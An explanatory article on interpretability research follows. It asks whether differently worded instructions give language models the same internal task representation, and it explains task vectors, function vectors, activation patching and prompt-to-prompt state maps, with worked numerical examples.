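# Do paraphrased instructions produce the same internal task representation in language models?

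## What would it mean for two wordings to share an internal task representation?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People direct it by writing what they want, and they can word the same request in many ways. Someone who wants the antonym of "push" might type "The antonym of push is", "Give me the antonym of the following word", "What word is the opposite of the word in the question?", or "Given a word, provide its antithesis". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several models on wordings like these in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. An English speaker would take all four as the same question, yet the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta has released for anyone to run, can differ by a factor of four between prompts on the same list of words. That range covers prompts that list worked examples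 as well as prompts that give an instruction.

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy scores alone why a model performs differently on two wordings of the same task. The wordings might produce the same internal representation of the task, with errors arising later, or each might produce a different one. With open-weight models, researchers can record the numbers the model computes internally, change them, and see how the output changes. Most of this work uses simple tasks (antonyms, capital cities, plurals) on models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to larger models and longer tasks.

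### Where researchers look inside a model

The model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer computes an update at every token position and adds it to what is already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component produce the updates. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the current position, and each layer has many heads working side by side. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position without consulting the others. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

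h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where a(ℓ, j) is the output of head j in that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Since the updates simply add up, a researcher can pick out the contribution of a single head and measure it, delete it or swap in another. The vector that a component computes at a given token and layer is an activation.

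Most studies take their measurements at the last token of the prompt. An attention head can draw only on the current position and those before it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), so the last token is the only position in the prompt with access to the whole request. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses this position because the model has not yet begun its response, so the response cannot have influenced the state.

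Experimental evidence also supports using the last token. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, copied activations from various tokens of a prompt full of worked examples into a prompt that gave no hint of the task. Activations from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task. Those from most of the other formatting tokens did not do so reliably, although a simple classifier could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. A token's activations can therefore contain information about the task without reliably making the model perform it in another prompt. The last token's state also reflects the particular input, such as "push" or "salty", so researchers average over many inputs.

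### Task representations, paraphrases and task shifts

A task representation is the information inside a model that specifies which task to perform, as distinct from the answer to a particular input. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". One attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces an output that translates into vocabulary words such as "cities" and "towns", while other heads produce outputs that translate into "Tokyo". The first output describes the task, since it would also fit a prompt about Chile or Egypt, whereas "Tokyo" is the answer for Japan.

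A paraphrase is a rewording of an instruction that a competent reader would understand as asking for the same task. Deciding whether two wordings qualify sometimes takes judgment. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates (fixed wordings with a slot for the input) for each of twelve tasks. "The past tense of {X} is" and "What is the past tense of {X}?" are clearly paraphrases. A third template for the same task is "Yesterday I {X}, so I", and someone who read it without context might well continue the story instead of giving the past tense. If a model does badly on a template like that, the template may be the cause.

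Wording can change a model's behaviour in two ways that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish. The model may perform the intended task less well (an accuracy drop), or it may perform a different task, perhaps very competently (a task shift). Yang and colleagues give an example of each for the same input. They wanted the model to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, and the correct answer was Dodge. Sometimes the model answered with the title of the film, a loose association that matches no obvious task. But when the prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and "America" is a sensible answer to a question about countries.

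One answer of this kind is only suggestive. Scoring a batch of answers twice, once against a list of makers and once against a list of countries, would give better evidence. If the maker score falls while the country score rises, the task has shifted, but if only the maker score falls, the model has just got worse at naming makers.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue more generally that prompts move behaviour in a direction as well as up or down. Some of their prompts ask whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and lean towards one of the three labels. They measure the lean as

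bias shift for label c = P(answer is c | prompt stressing c) − P(answer is c | neutral prompt)

Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 sentence pairs "contradiction" under the neutral prompt and 45 under the prompt that stresses contradiction. The shift is 0.15, regardless of any change in accuracy. The prompts deliberately differ in emphasis, so they are not paraphrases, and favouring a label more often does not amount to taking up a new task. However, a shift in labels can also be measured separately from accuracy when the prompts are paraphrases.

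### Three senses of "the same representation"

Studies differ in what they mean by "the same" representation. Some mean that the same components are active. Every attention head computes something on every prompt, so in practice "active" means that a head passes some test, such as having a large causal effect on the answer. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, ranked heads by this effect, once for written instructions and once for worked examples. The two top-twenty lists shared only four heads in the Llama-3.1-8B models and seven in the Llama-3.2-3B models.

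Others mean that the activations point in the same direction, which they usually measure with cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Two vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the result at 0.96, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

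The third meaning is interchangeability, where replacing the activation from one prompt with the activation from another leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers test this with activation patching, which inserts an activation saved from one run into another. Yang and colleagues saved average head outputs from several wordings of an instruction and from worked examples, then scaled up each set and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from the different wordings and from the examples raised accuracy on the capital-city task by similar amounts, but outputs saved from prompts about Japan's currency did not.

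None of these implies the others. A shared component can carry different content. For example, the head that yields "cities" on capital-city prompts yields "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. A shared direction also doesn't guarantee a shared effect. Yang and colleagues amplified the heads associated with Python on a prompt that called for JavaScript. With a small multiplier the model still wrote JavaScript, with a moderate one it switched to Python, and with a large one it only repeated the word "Python". The three inserted vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, because multiplying a vector changes only its length.

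Nadaf's results on function vectors support the same conclusion. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced these vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) to carry a task from one run to another. In each of six models, Nadaf found thousands of cases in which the vectors from two templates had a cosine similarity above 0.80, yet the vector from one gave accuracy below 0.40 under the other. Some of those vectors had hardly worked under their own template, which explains part of the failure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse for steering vectors derived from the same data with seven types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their effects on behaviour were much alike.

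Cosine similarity weighs every number in a state equally, but the later layers of a network may not. If those layers respond only to the first number in a two-number state, then (1, 5) and (1, −5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.92. The states (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have opposite effects, although their similarity is 0.98. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) prove a related result about whole networks. They show that two-layer linear networks can compute different functions with similar representations, or the same function with different representations. They also show that representation and function are more closely linked in networks whose behaviour survives random changes to their parameters, because those networks must use task-specific representations.

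Interchangeability can also be partial. Opiełka and colleagues extracted antonym vectors from examples in three formats and added each to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B on a prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The French vector may well have encoded the idea of an opposite, but it also encoded the language.

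### Four ways internal states and tasks can line up

Two runs of a language model can be similar in their internal states, in what they produce, in both, or in neither. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls similarity of internal states representational and similarity of outputs functional. The hardest case to illustrate is the one where the states are similar but the tasks differ. If the activations at every position matched exactly at some layer, everything computed after that layer would match too, so this case can arise only when the states are similar by a coarser measure or when only some of the activations match.

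The nearest example is *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), which gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of a request to count a word that occurs ten times in a list. The paper used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final output. Just before layer 26, the leading number was 10 for two of the wordings, but the model then answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. Both wordings presumably set the model counting, so the different answers do not prove a difference in tasks. The two internal states may also have differed in ways that the leading number does not show.

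| Internal states | Task performed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Same | Head outputs saved from different wordings of the capital-city task have similar effects in a bare prompt (Yang and colleagues) |
| Alike | Different | Nearest case: two counting prompts share the leading number 10 before layer 26, but the answers are 14 and 10 (Venkatesh) |
| Different | Same | Instructions and worked examples for the same tasks have only 4 to 7 of their 20 top heads in common (Davidson and colleagues) |
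| Different | Different | An ambiguous example weakens the heads for "maker" and strengthens those for "country", and the model names a country (Yang and colleagues) |

The table compares wordings only with each other, and two wordings can lead the model to the same wrong task. If two requests for a product's maker both led the model to name countries, their internal states might match perfectly, and the pair would belong in the top row. Venkatesh's experiment includes a milder case. For the other three wordings, the leading number before layer 26 was 8. Two of them produced 8 as the final answer, which was wrong, and the third produced the correct answer, 10. To check whether the model has the right task, a researcher needs to compare the pair with something else, such as activations from prompts the model is known to answer correctly.

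### What each answer would explain

If paraphrases do lead to one shared task representation, sensitivity to wording must have some cause other than the model representing the wrong task. Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that equivalent prompts activate the same heads to different degrees, and that other associations outweigh the task signal when it is weak. Later processing could also be the cause. In Venkatesh's failing models, the correct count is recoverable from the activations at every layer after the initial embedding, until an MLP late in the network overwrites it. On either account, the repair would be to amplify or protect the signal, and anyone monitoring the model's task could look for one pattern across all wordings.

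If each wording produces its own representation, the differences between representations might explain the differences in the model's answers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) takes this view. It treats the model as a smooth function and uses a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the gap between two prompts in the log-probability of an answer is roughly g · (h₁ − h₂). Here h₁ and h₂ are the internal states, and g is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the state. The gap can be no larger than the length of g times the distance between the states. Prompts with the same meaning did not cluster together inside the models, so this upper bound stays high, and it correlated with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But a high bound does not guarantee a large gap, because two states can lie far apart along directions that hardly affect the answer, as (1, 5) and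 (1, −5) do in the toy case.

Some components may also represent the task in a common form while others represent it in a form tied to the wording. It would then matter a great deal which components drive the output. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads that encode a relation such as "opposite of" similarly across formats are largely different from the heads with the greatest causal effect on the answer. A model could therefore have a shared representation of the task and still fail on half the paraphrases.

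## How is a task representation extracted from a model's activations?

To compare the task representations behind two wordings, researchers first need to extract them from the model. Two groups published methods for this in October 2023, and most later studies use one of them or a close variant. Both groups began with worked examples and left written instructions to later work. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", no word names the task, so a model that continues with "Yellow" must have inferred it from the pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same.

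### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model deals with such a prompt in two stages. It compresses the examples S into a single vector θ, and then it applies θ to the new input x:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

T is the whole model, A is the stage that infers the task, and f is the stage that carries it out. The hypothesis is that both stages happen at the last token of the prompt, which is an arrow. The first L layers would compute the task representation θ, and the remaining layers would use it.

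An ordinary run doesn't keep the stages apart. While the first L layers build up the state at the arrow, they can attend to "Corn", so that state may already contain something about corn. The later layers can also attend to the examples directly, and may not need θ at all. The extraction procedure rules out both possibilities:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy input, such as "Plum →".
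2. Save the residual-stream state at the final arrow after layer L. This state is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on the real input alone, "Corn →", with no examples.
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

Overwriting a state in this way is called activation patching. The later layers can still get the word "Corn" from its own position, but they can now get information about the examples only from the saved vector. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a development set and keeping the best one, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all their models.

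They tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt, while prompts with neither examples nor a patch reached only 10 to 20 percent. They also extracted 50 vectors per task, changing the examples and the dummy input each time, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

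In another test, Hendel and colleagues showed the model examples of one task while inserting the vector of another. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense, the model normally got 96 percent right. When they inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the correct "-ing" form 95 percent of the time, although every example in the prompt was in the past tense. The effect was weaker for other pairs of tasks. With examples that gave the next letter of the alphabet, inserting the vector for capitalising a letter made the model capitalise the letter in 77 percent of cases.

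*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) turns this kind of result into a criterion. A model has formed a task vector if its accuracy with patching is higher than with the bare prompt and close to its accuracy with examples. If a model scores 50 percent with examples and 5 percent without, a vector that brings it to 45 percent meets the criterion, even though more than half the answers are wrong.

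### Function vectors and the causal indirect effect

Todd and colleagues (2024) first tried a similar method, averaging the last-token state over many antonym prompts and adding the average to the state of a bare prompt at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The model then produced antonyms 24.3 percent of the time. But a residual-stream state contains the output of every earlier head and MLP, most of which may have little to do with antonyms, so the researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the task.

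For each head j in layer ℓ, they first took the average output at the last token over the set P of prompts that demonstrate the task:

ā(ℓ, j) = (1/|P|) Σ a(ℓ, j)(p), summed over the prompts p in P

They then spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "up" and "tall" with "wet". The format and the vocabulary stay the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate a task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the correct answer recovered. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

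CIE(ℓ, j) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā(ℓ, j)) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Averaging over many shuffled prompts and all the tasks gives the average indirect effect. The heads with the highest averages form a set H, and the function vector of a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), summed over the heads in H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has three heads and the only task is antonyms. One shuffled prompt ends in "push", and the model gives "pull" a probability of 0.10. Another ends in "hot", and "cold" gets 0.20. Restoring each head in turn might give these results:

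| Head restored | P("pull"), from 0.10 | P("cold"), from 0.20 | Indirect effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.24 and 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.00 |

A researcher who keeps two heads would choose A and B. If their average outputs on intact antonym prompts are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0), the function vector is their sum, (3, 3, 1). It excludes head C's output.

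Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. They used the same heads for every task, so only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They then added the vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through the layers. On prompts without examples, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, while adding the average of the whole state raised it to only 9.5 percent. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The effect was much weaker when the vector was added in late layers, which suggests that it works by triggering further computation rather than pushing the model directly towards an answer.

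### Which heads a model needs

The indirect effect shows whether restoring a head helps the model on a spoiled prompt, not whether the model depends on that head when the prompt is intact. For some years the leading explanation of in-context learning had been a different component, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. For example, after "Potter said … Potter", it promotes "said".

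In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads by disabling each kind separately in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced a head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes the information about the current task. Few-shot accuracy, measured with ten worked examples in the prompt, fell much further when they disabled function vector heads than induction heads.

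In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so disabling a batch of induction heads also disables some heads that carry the task, which complicates the comparison. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, disabling induction heads in models above one billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still did serious damage when they spared the top induction heads.

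In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models develop the more abstract function vector mechanism, although some function vector heads never had a high induction score.

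Their results support looking for the task in causally chosen heads, at least in prompts with examples, but the results depend on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier researchers had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models.

### Subtracting one average from another

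A simpler method dispenses with scoring heads. The researcher averages the last token's state over two sets of prompts and subtracts. In the version that Nadaf used, one set contains correct worked examples and the other contains bare prompts:

v(ℓ) = average of h(ℓ) with examples − average of h(ℓ) without examples

The researcher then adds αv(ℓ) to the last token's state in a new run, where α is a multiplier. Nadaf tried values of α from 0.5 to 5 at different layers and reported the best accuracy. Some studies also call v(ℓ) a function vector, although it contains the output of every component up to layer ℓ, not just a few heads.

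The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common on average. In an invented example where each state is two numbers, antonym prompts average (10, 1), capital-city prompts average (10, −1) and bare prompts average (10, 0). The first number is the same in all three averages, so it carries no information about the task, but it is large enough to give the antonym and capital-city averages a cosine similarity of 0.98. Comparing raw states can therefore suggest convergence between almost any two tasks. Subtracting the bare-prompt average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

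Subtraction also preserves differences between the prompt sets that are unrelated to the task. A prompt with examples is longer than a bare one and contains answers as well as questions. If the model represents the presence of examples in the same way for every task, that signal ends up in every vector and makes the vectors more alike than the tasks are. A comparison set with shuffled examples would cancel more of this signal, since its prompts have the same length and layout as those with intact examples.

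In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) apply subtraction to single attention heads. They estimate from a large body of text how much attention a head usually pays from one type of token to another, then use this to predict the head's output from the tokens in a prompt, ignoring their order. The difference between the actual and predicted output reflects what the head does with this particular context. On prompts with worked examples, these differences work as function vectors. Choosing heads by the size of the difference gave transfer accuracy comparable to choosing them by indirect effect, and the first method takes a single forward pass instead of a separate intervention for each head.

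### What the extracted vector is

A function vector isn't an average of the task's answers, though it can resemble one. When Todd and colleagues translated their vectors into vocabulary words, the vector for plurals gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "phones", but the one for English-to-French translation gave nonsense fragments. They then built new vectors to match only the top 100 words of each original. For antonyms, the original vector was 48.2 percent accurate on bare prompts, while the rebuilt one was 4.8 percent accurate. Matching the whole vocabulary raised accuracy to 39.6 percent. Nadaf likewise found vectors that gave more than 90 percent accuracy but translated into incoherent lists of words.

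A vector of this kind seems to call up a procedure stored elsewhere in the network rather than contain the skill itself. In the six models Nadaf tested, vectors tended to work better on tasks the model already did well from a bare prompt, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on the same task can also vary widely between models. Vectors for naming the category a word belongs to reached 90.2 percent in the base version of Gemma-2-9B but 8.5 percent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

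Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J correctly named the capital of the last country in a list 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when given ten worked examples and 15 percent with the function vector extracted directly from that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6 percent, compared with 45 percent with examples.

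These experiments show that inserting an extracted vector at a suitable place is enough to make a model do a task it can already do. The original run may have held the same information in other places too, and a different vector might have worked equally well. Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

### When the vector appears, and how far it reaches

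In the experiment described in the first section, Li and colleagues used the task vector method on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They found usable vectors at the colon just before the answer but at few other formatting tokens, and results were similar in Qwen3 models. The colon's vector improved as they added examples to the prompt, so information about the task builds up over the whole prompt but takes a usable form only where the model is about to answer.

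Two of their 14 simple tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, were exceptions. The models counted much better with more examples, but a vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which a state copied from a single token and layer may not supply.

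When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the colon supported only the first. Usable representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, although patching those commas alone did not fully restore performance. The antonym task's vector also differed slightly depending on whether the task stood alone or came first in a chain, even though both vectors led to the same antonyms. A small difference between the vectors of two paraphrases could likewise come from the surrounding context rather than the task itself.

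### Where a single vector falls short

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a task vector acts like one worked example blended from all the examples in the prompt, which would explain what it can and cannot express. In a simplified transformer, a single example that pairs the input vector x̄ with the output vector ȳ leads the model to multiply each new input by the matrix W = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along the direction of ȳ.

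A single rank-one matrix W should fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and also "A" into "a". If x and y are the vectors for "a" and "A", the task requires Wx = y and Wy = x. Because W has rank one, all its outputs lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is either 1 or −1. W can therefore swap x and y only if they are identical or exact opposites.

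Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. They call the two-way tasks bijections, because each item has exactly one partner. Each table cell gives accuracy with worked examples, then accuracy with a task vector.

| Task | Forward only | Backward only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
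| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

The clearest result is for letter case. The model did the two-way task perfectly with examples, but with the vector it produced the right letter in the wrong case almost half the time. The French result is harder to interpret because the model scored only 54 percent even with examples. Two tasks did not have this problem, as the algebra allows. With the vector, the model scored 0.98 on copying a letter and 0.73 on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the case y = −x. Its antonym score with examples was 0.83.

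The proof covers a simplified network, and the experiments only show that a real model fails in the cases where the proof implies it should. Using more vectors improved accuracy slightly. On two-way tasks in Llama-13B, accuracy was 67.2 percent with four-example prompts, 70.4 percent when one vector was supplied at the final arrow, and 72.5 percent when a vector was supplied at every arrow.

Newer models show a similar gap on other tasks. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested the two original methods, task vectors and function vectors, on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a task vector scored 88 percent on putting words in upper case, compared with 100 percent for worked examples. It scored 6 percent on reversing a sequence, compared with 48 percent for examples, and 2 percent on removing duplicates, compared with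 38 percent. Function vectors did no better on the last two tasks in that model, but in Qwen3-8B they scored 57 percent on removing duplicates, compared with 77 percent for examples.

Xiong and colleagues trace part of the problem to what examples do inside a head. A head's output is an average of vectors from earlier tokens, weighted by attention. Splitting that average into the part that comes from the examples and the part that comes from everything else gives an exact identity:

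u = w·u′ + b

u is the head's output with the examples present, u′ is what the output would be if the head could not attend to them, w is the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and b is the contribution of the examples. If 70 percent of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.3, and the head's response to the input shrinks to less than a third while b comes in on top. A fixed vector can supply b but leaves out the shrinking, which depends on the input because it multiplies u′.

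They therefore saved w and b for every head and replayed both in runs without examples, which brought accuracy on reversing to 52 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the replay reached 39 percent on reversing when it covered all tokens, but only 8 percent when it covered just the fixed template tokens and left out the input words and the output. For simple lexical tasks such as translation, the template tokens alone were enough. On a task like reversing, two paraphrases could therefore match perfectly at the last token while most of the relevant computation happened at other positions, which a last-token comparison would miss.

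### Choices that can change the verdict

Several choices made during extraction can affect whether two wordings appear to converge. One is the layer, and the best layer depends on the method. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors and task vectors on negation tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. For identifying the negating word in a sentence, function vectors worked best in middle layers and task vectors in late ones. They suggest that a task vector can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, whereas a function vector is only added to it. If a study compares two wordings at one fixed layer, the task representation for one of them may still be incomplete there. Choosing the best layer separately for each wording avoids this problem, but the two vectors may then come from different layers, where the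 same direction may not mean the same thing.

The choice of token raises a similar difficulty. "The antonym of push is" ends in "is", while "What is the antonym of push?" ends in a question mark. The activations at these final tokens differ partly because the tokens differ, regardless of how the model represents the task. Adding the same closing marker to both prompts, such as "A:", lets researchers compare activations at matching tokens, but it also changes the prompts.

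When a task representation is built from selected attention heads, the selection rule can decide the result. Opiełka and colleagues build concept vectors from heads that encode a relation similarly across formats, and these are mostly not the heads with the largest indirect effects. Two formats could therefore appear to be represented differently when compared using the heads with the largest indirect effects, but alike when compared using the concept vector heads. Choosing the top 2 percent of a ranking also selects heads even if they have little effect. Yin and Steinhardt found very low scores in Llama 2 7B, and in Pythia 2.8B the function vector failed to recover most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples.

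Researchers must also decide which prompts to average. Todd and colleagues included only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first, and they tested the vectors only on inputs that the model answered correctly with ten examples. They report similar results when the tests include the other inputs. Yanaka and Yamamoto applied the same filter to their test items. Filtering is reasonable when the goal is a clean vector for a task, but in a study of paraphrases it would remove the cases where rewording makes the model fail, which the study set out to explain.

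Suppose a model's state is (1, 0) whenever it performs the intended task and (0, 1) whenever it performs another task. It succeeds on 90 of 100 prompts under one wording and on 30 of 100 under a second. Averaging the states over only the successful prompts gives (1, 0) for both wordings, with a cosine similarity of 1. Averaging over all the prompts gives (0.9, 0.1) for the first wording and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.49.

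## Does a reworded instruction change the model's internal state in the same way?

Task vectors and function vectors average over many inputs, so they can't show how an instruction rearranges those inputs relative to each other. For example, a model might group travel stories together when asked about topic, but joyful stories together when asked about emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied both the average change and the rearrangement. They gave a model the same texts or images under two prompts, A and B, and searched for a single map that turns the internal states under A into those under B. They then checked whether a map learned from a rewording of B also predicts the states under the original B.

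The study covered three language models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. One of its datasets contains 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. Prompt A might be "What topic is this text about?" and prompt B "What emotion does this text express?" The researchers ran each story with each prompt and recorded the state of the prompt's last token at every layer. Switching prompts hardly changed the states in the early layers but changed them a great deal in the last ones. The squared distance between the two sets of states, divided by the squared size of the first set, rose from below 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 in the last.

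### Five maps from one prompt to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps, each of which includes the one before it as a special case.

| Map | What it does to every state x | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Adds the same vector | x + b |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | Turns or mirrors the whole set and enlarges or shrinks it evenly | b + c(x − a)Q |
| Rotation with axis scaling | Turns or mirrors the set, then stretches each axis by its own factor | b + (x − a)QD |
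| Affine | Makes each number in the new state any weighted sum of the old numbers, plus a constant | b + (x − a)M |
| Nonlinear | Passes the state through a small neural network | b + g(x − a) |

For the shift, b is the average state under B minus the average state under A, the same kind of subtraction that produces some function vectors. In the other maps, a is the average under A and b is the average under B. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a positive number, D holds one stretching factor per axis, M can be any matrix, and g is the network. The same map must work for every input. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted it on four fifths of the stories and tested it on the rest, so memorising individual stories would not improve the test result.

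They scored map k by the share of the change that it explains:

R²(k) = (RSS₀ − RSS(k)) / RSS₀

RSS₀ is the total squared distance between the states under A and the states under B, and RSS(k) is the squared distance that remains after applying the map. A map's own contribution is its R² minus the R² of the simpler map before it.

An invented example with two-number states shows how a shift can explain almost everything and still miss what matters.

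| Story | State under A (topic) | State under B (emotion) |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful, about a career | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Sad, about a career | (0, 1) | (10, 4) |
| Joyful, about travel | (4, 0) | (11, 0) |
| Sad, about travel | (4, 1) | (11, 4) |

The squared distances between the columns are 100, 109, 49 and 58, so RSS₀ is 316. The averages are (2, 0.5) and (10.5, 2), so the best shift is (8.5, 1.5). After that shift, every state is still off by 1.5 in each number. The total squared distance is then 18, which gives an R² of 298/316, or 0.94. But the shifted states still group the stories by topic, because adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the distances between them. To group them by emotion, the map must also divide the spread of the first number by four and multiply the spread of the second by four.

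### What each map recovers

In the real models, the shift explained the largest share of the change, particularly in early layers. The affine map added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. This order held on average for all six kinds of prompt pair, including those where prompt A was an irrelevant question. The more complex maps contributed mainly in middle and deep layers.

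Cheng and Kriegeskorte also checked whether the mapped states were arranged as the target task requires, with stories that express the same emotion close together. Neither a shift nor a rotation with uniform scaling can improve this arrangement, since both preserve the relative distances between states. Axis scaling helped somewhat, the affine map came close to the arrangement under prompt B, and the nonlinear map did only slightly better. So most of the movement is common to all the inputs, but most of the regrouping comes from the smaller part that a shift doesn't capture.

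To test how the maps affect behaviour, the researchers ran the model on prompt A, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model finish. In one case, prompt A was "What is the capital of France?" and prompt B was "How many people are in this image?" LLaVA-OneVision-7B normally answered "Paris". In the published examples, a shift at layer 22 made it answer "two" whatever the image showed. Rotation with uniform scaling produced answers that varied with the image, and in five of the seven examples the number matched the model's answer when they inserted the actual state from prompt B. The shift seems to have supplied the counting task, while the rotation used information about the image that the state already held. Across models and datasets, the shift moved behaviour towards prompt B, and each more complex map moved it further.

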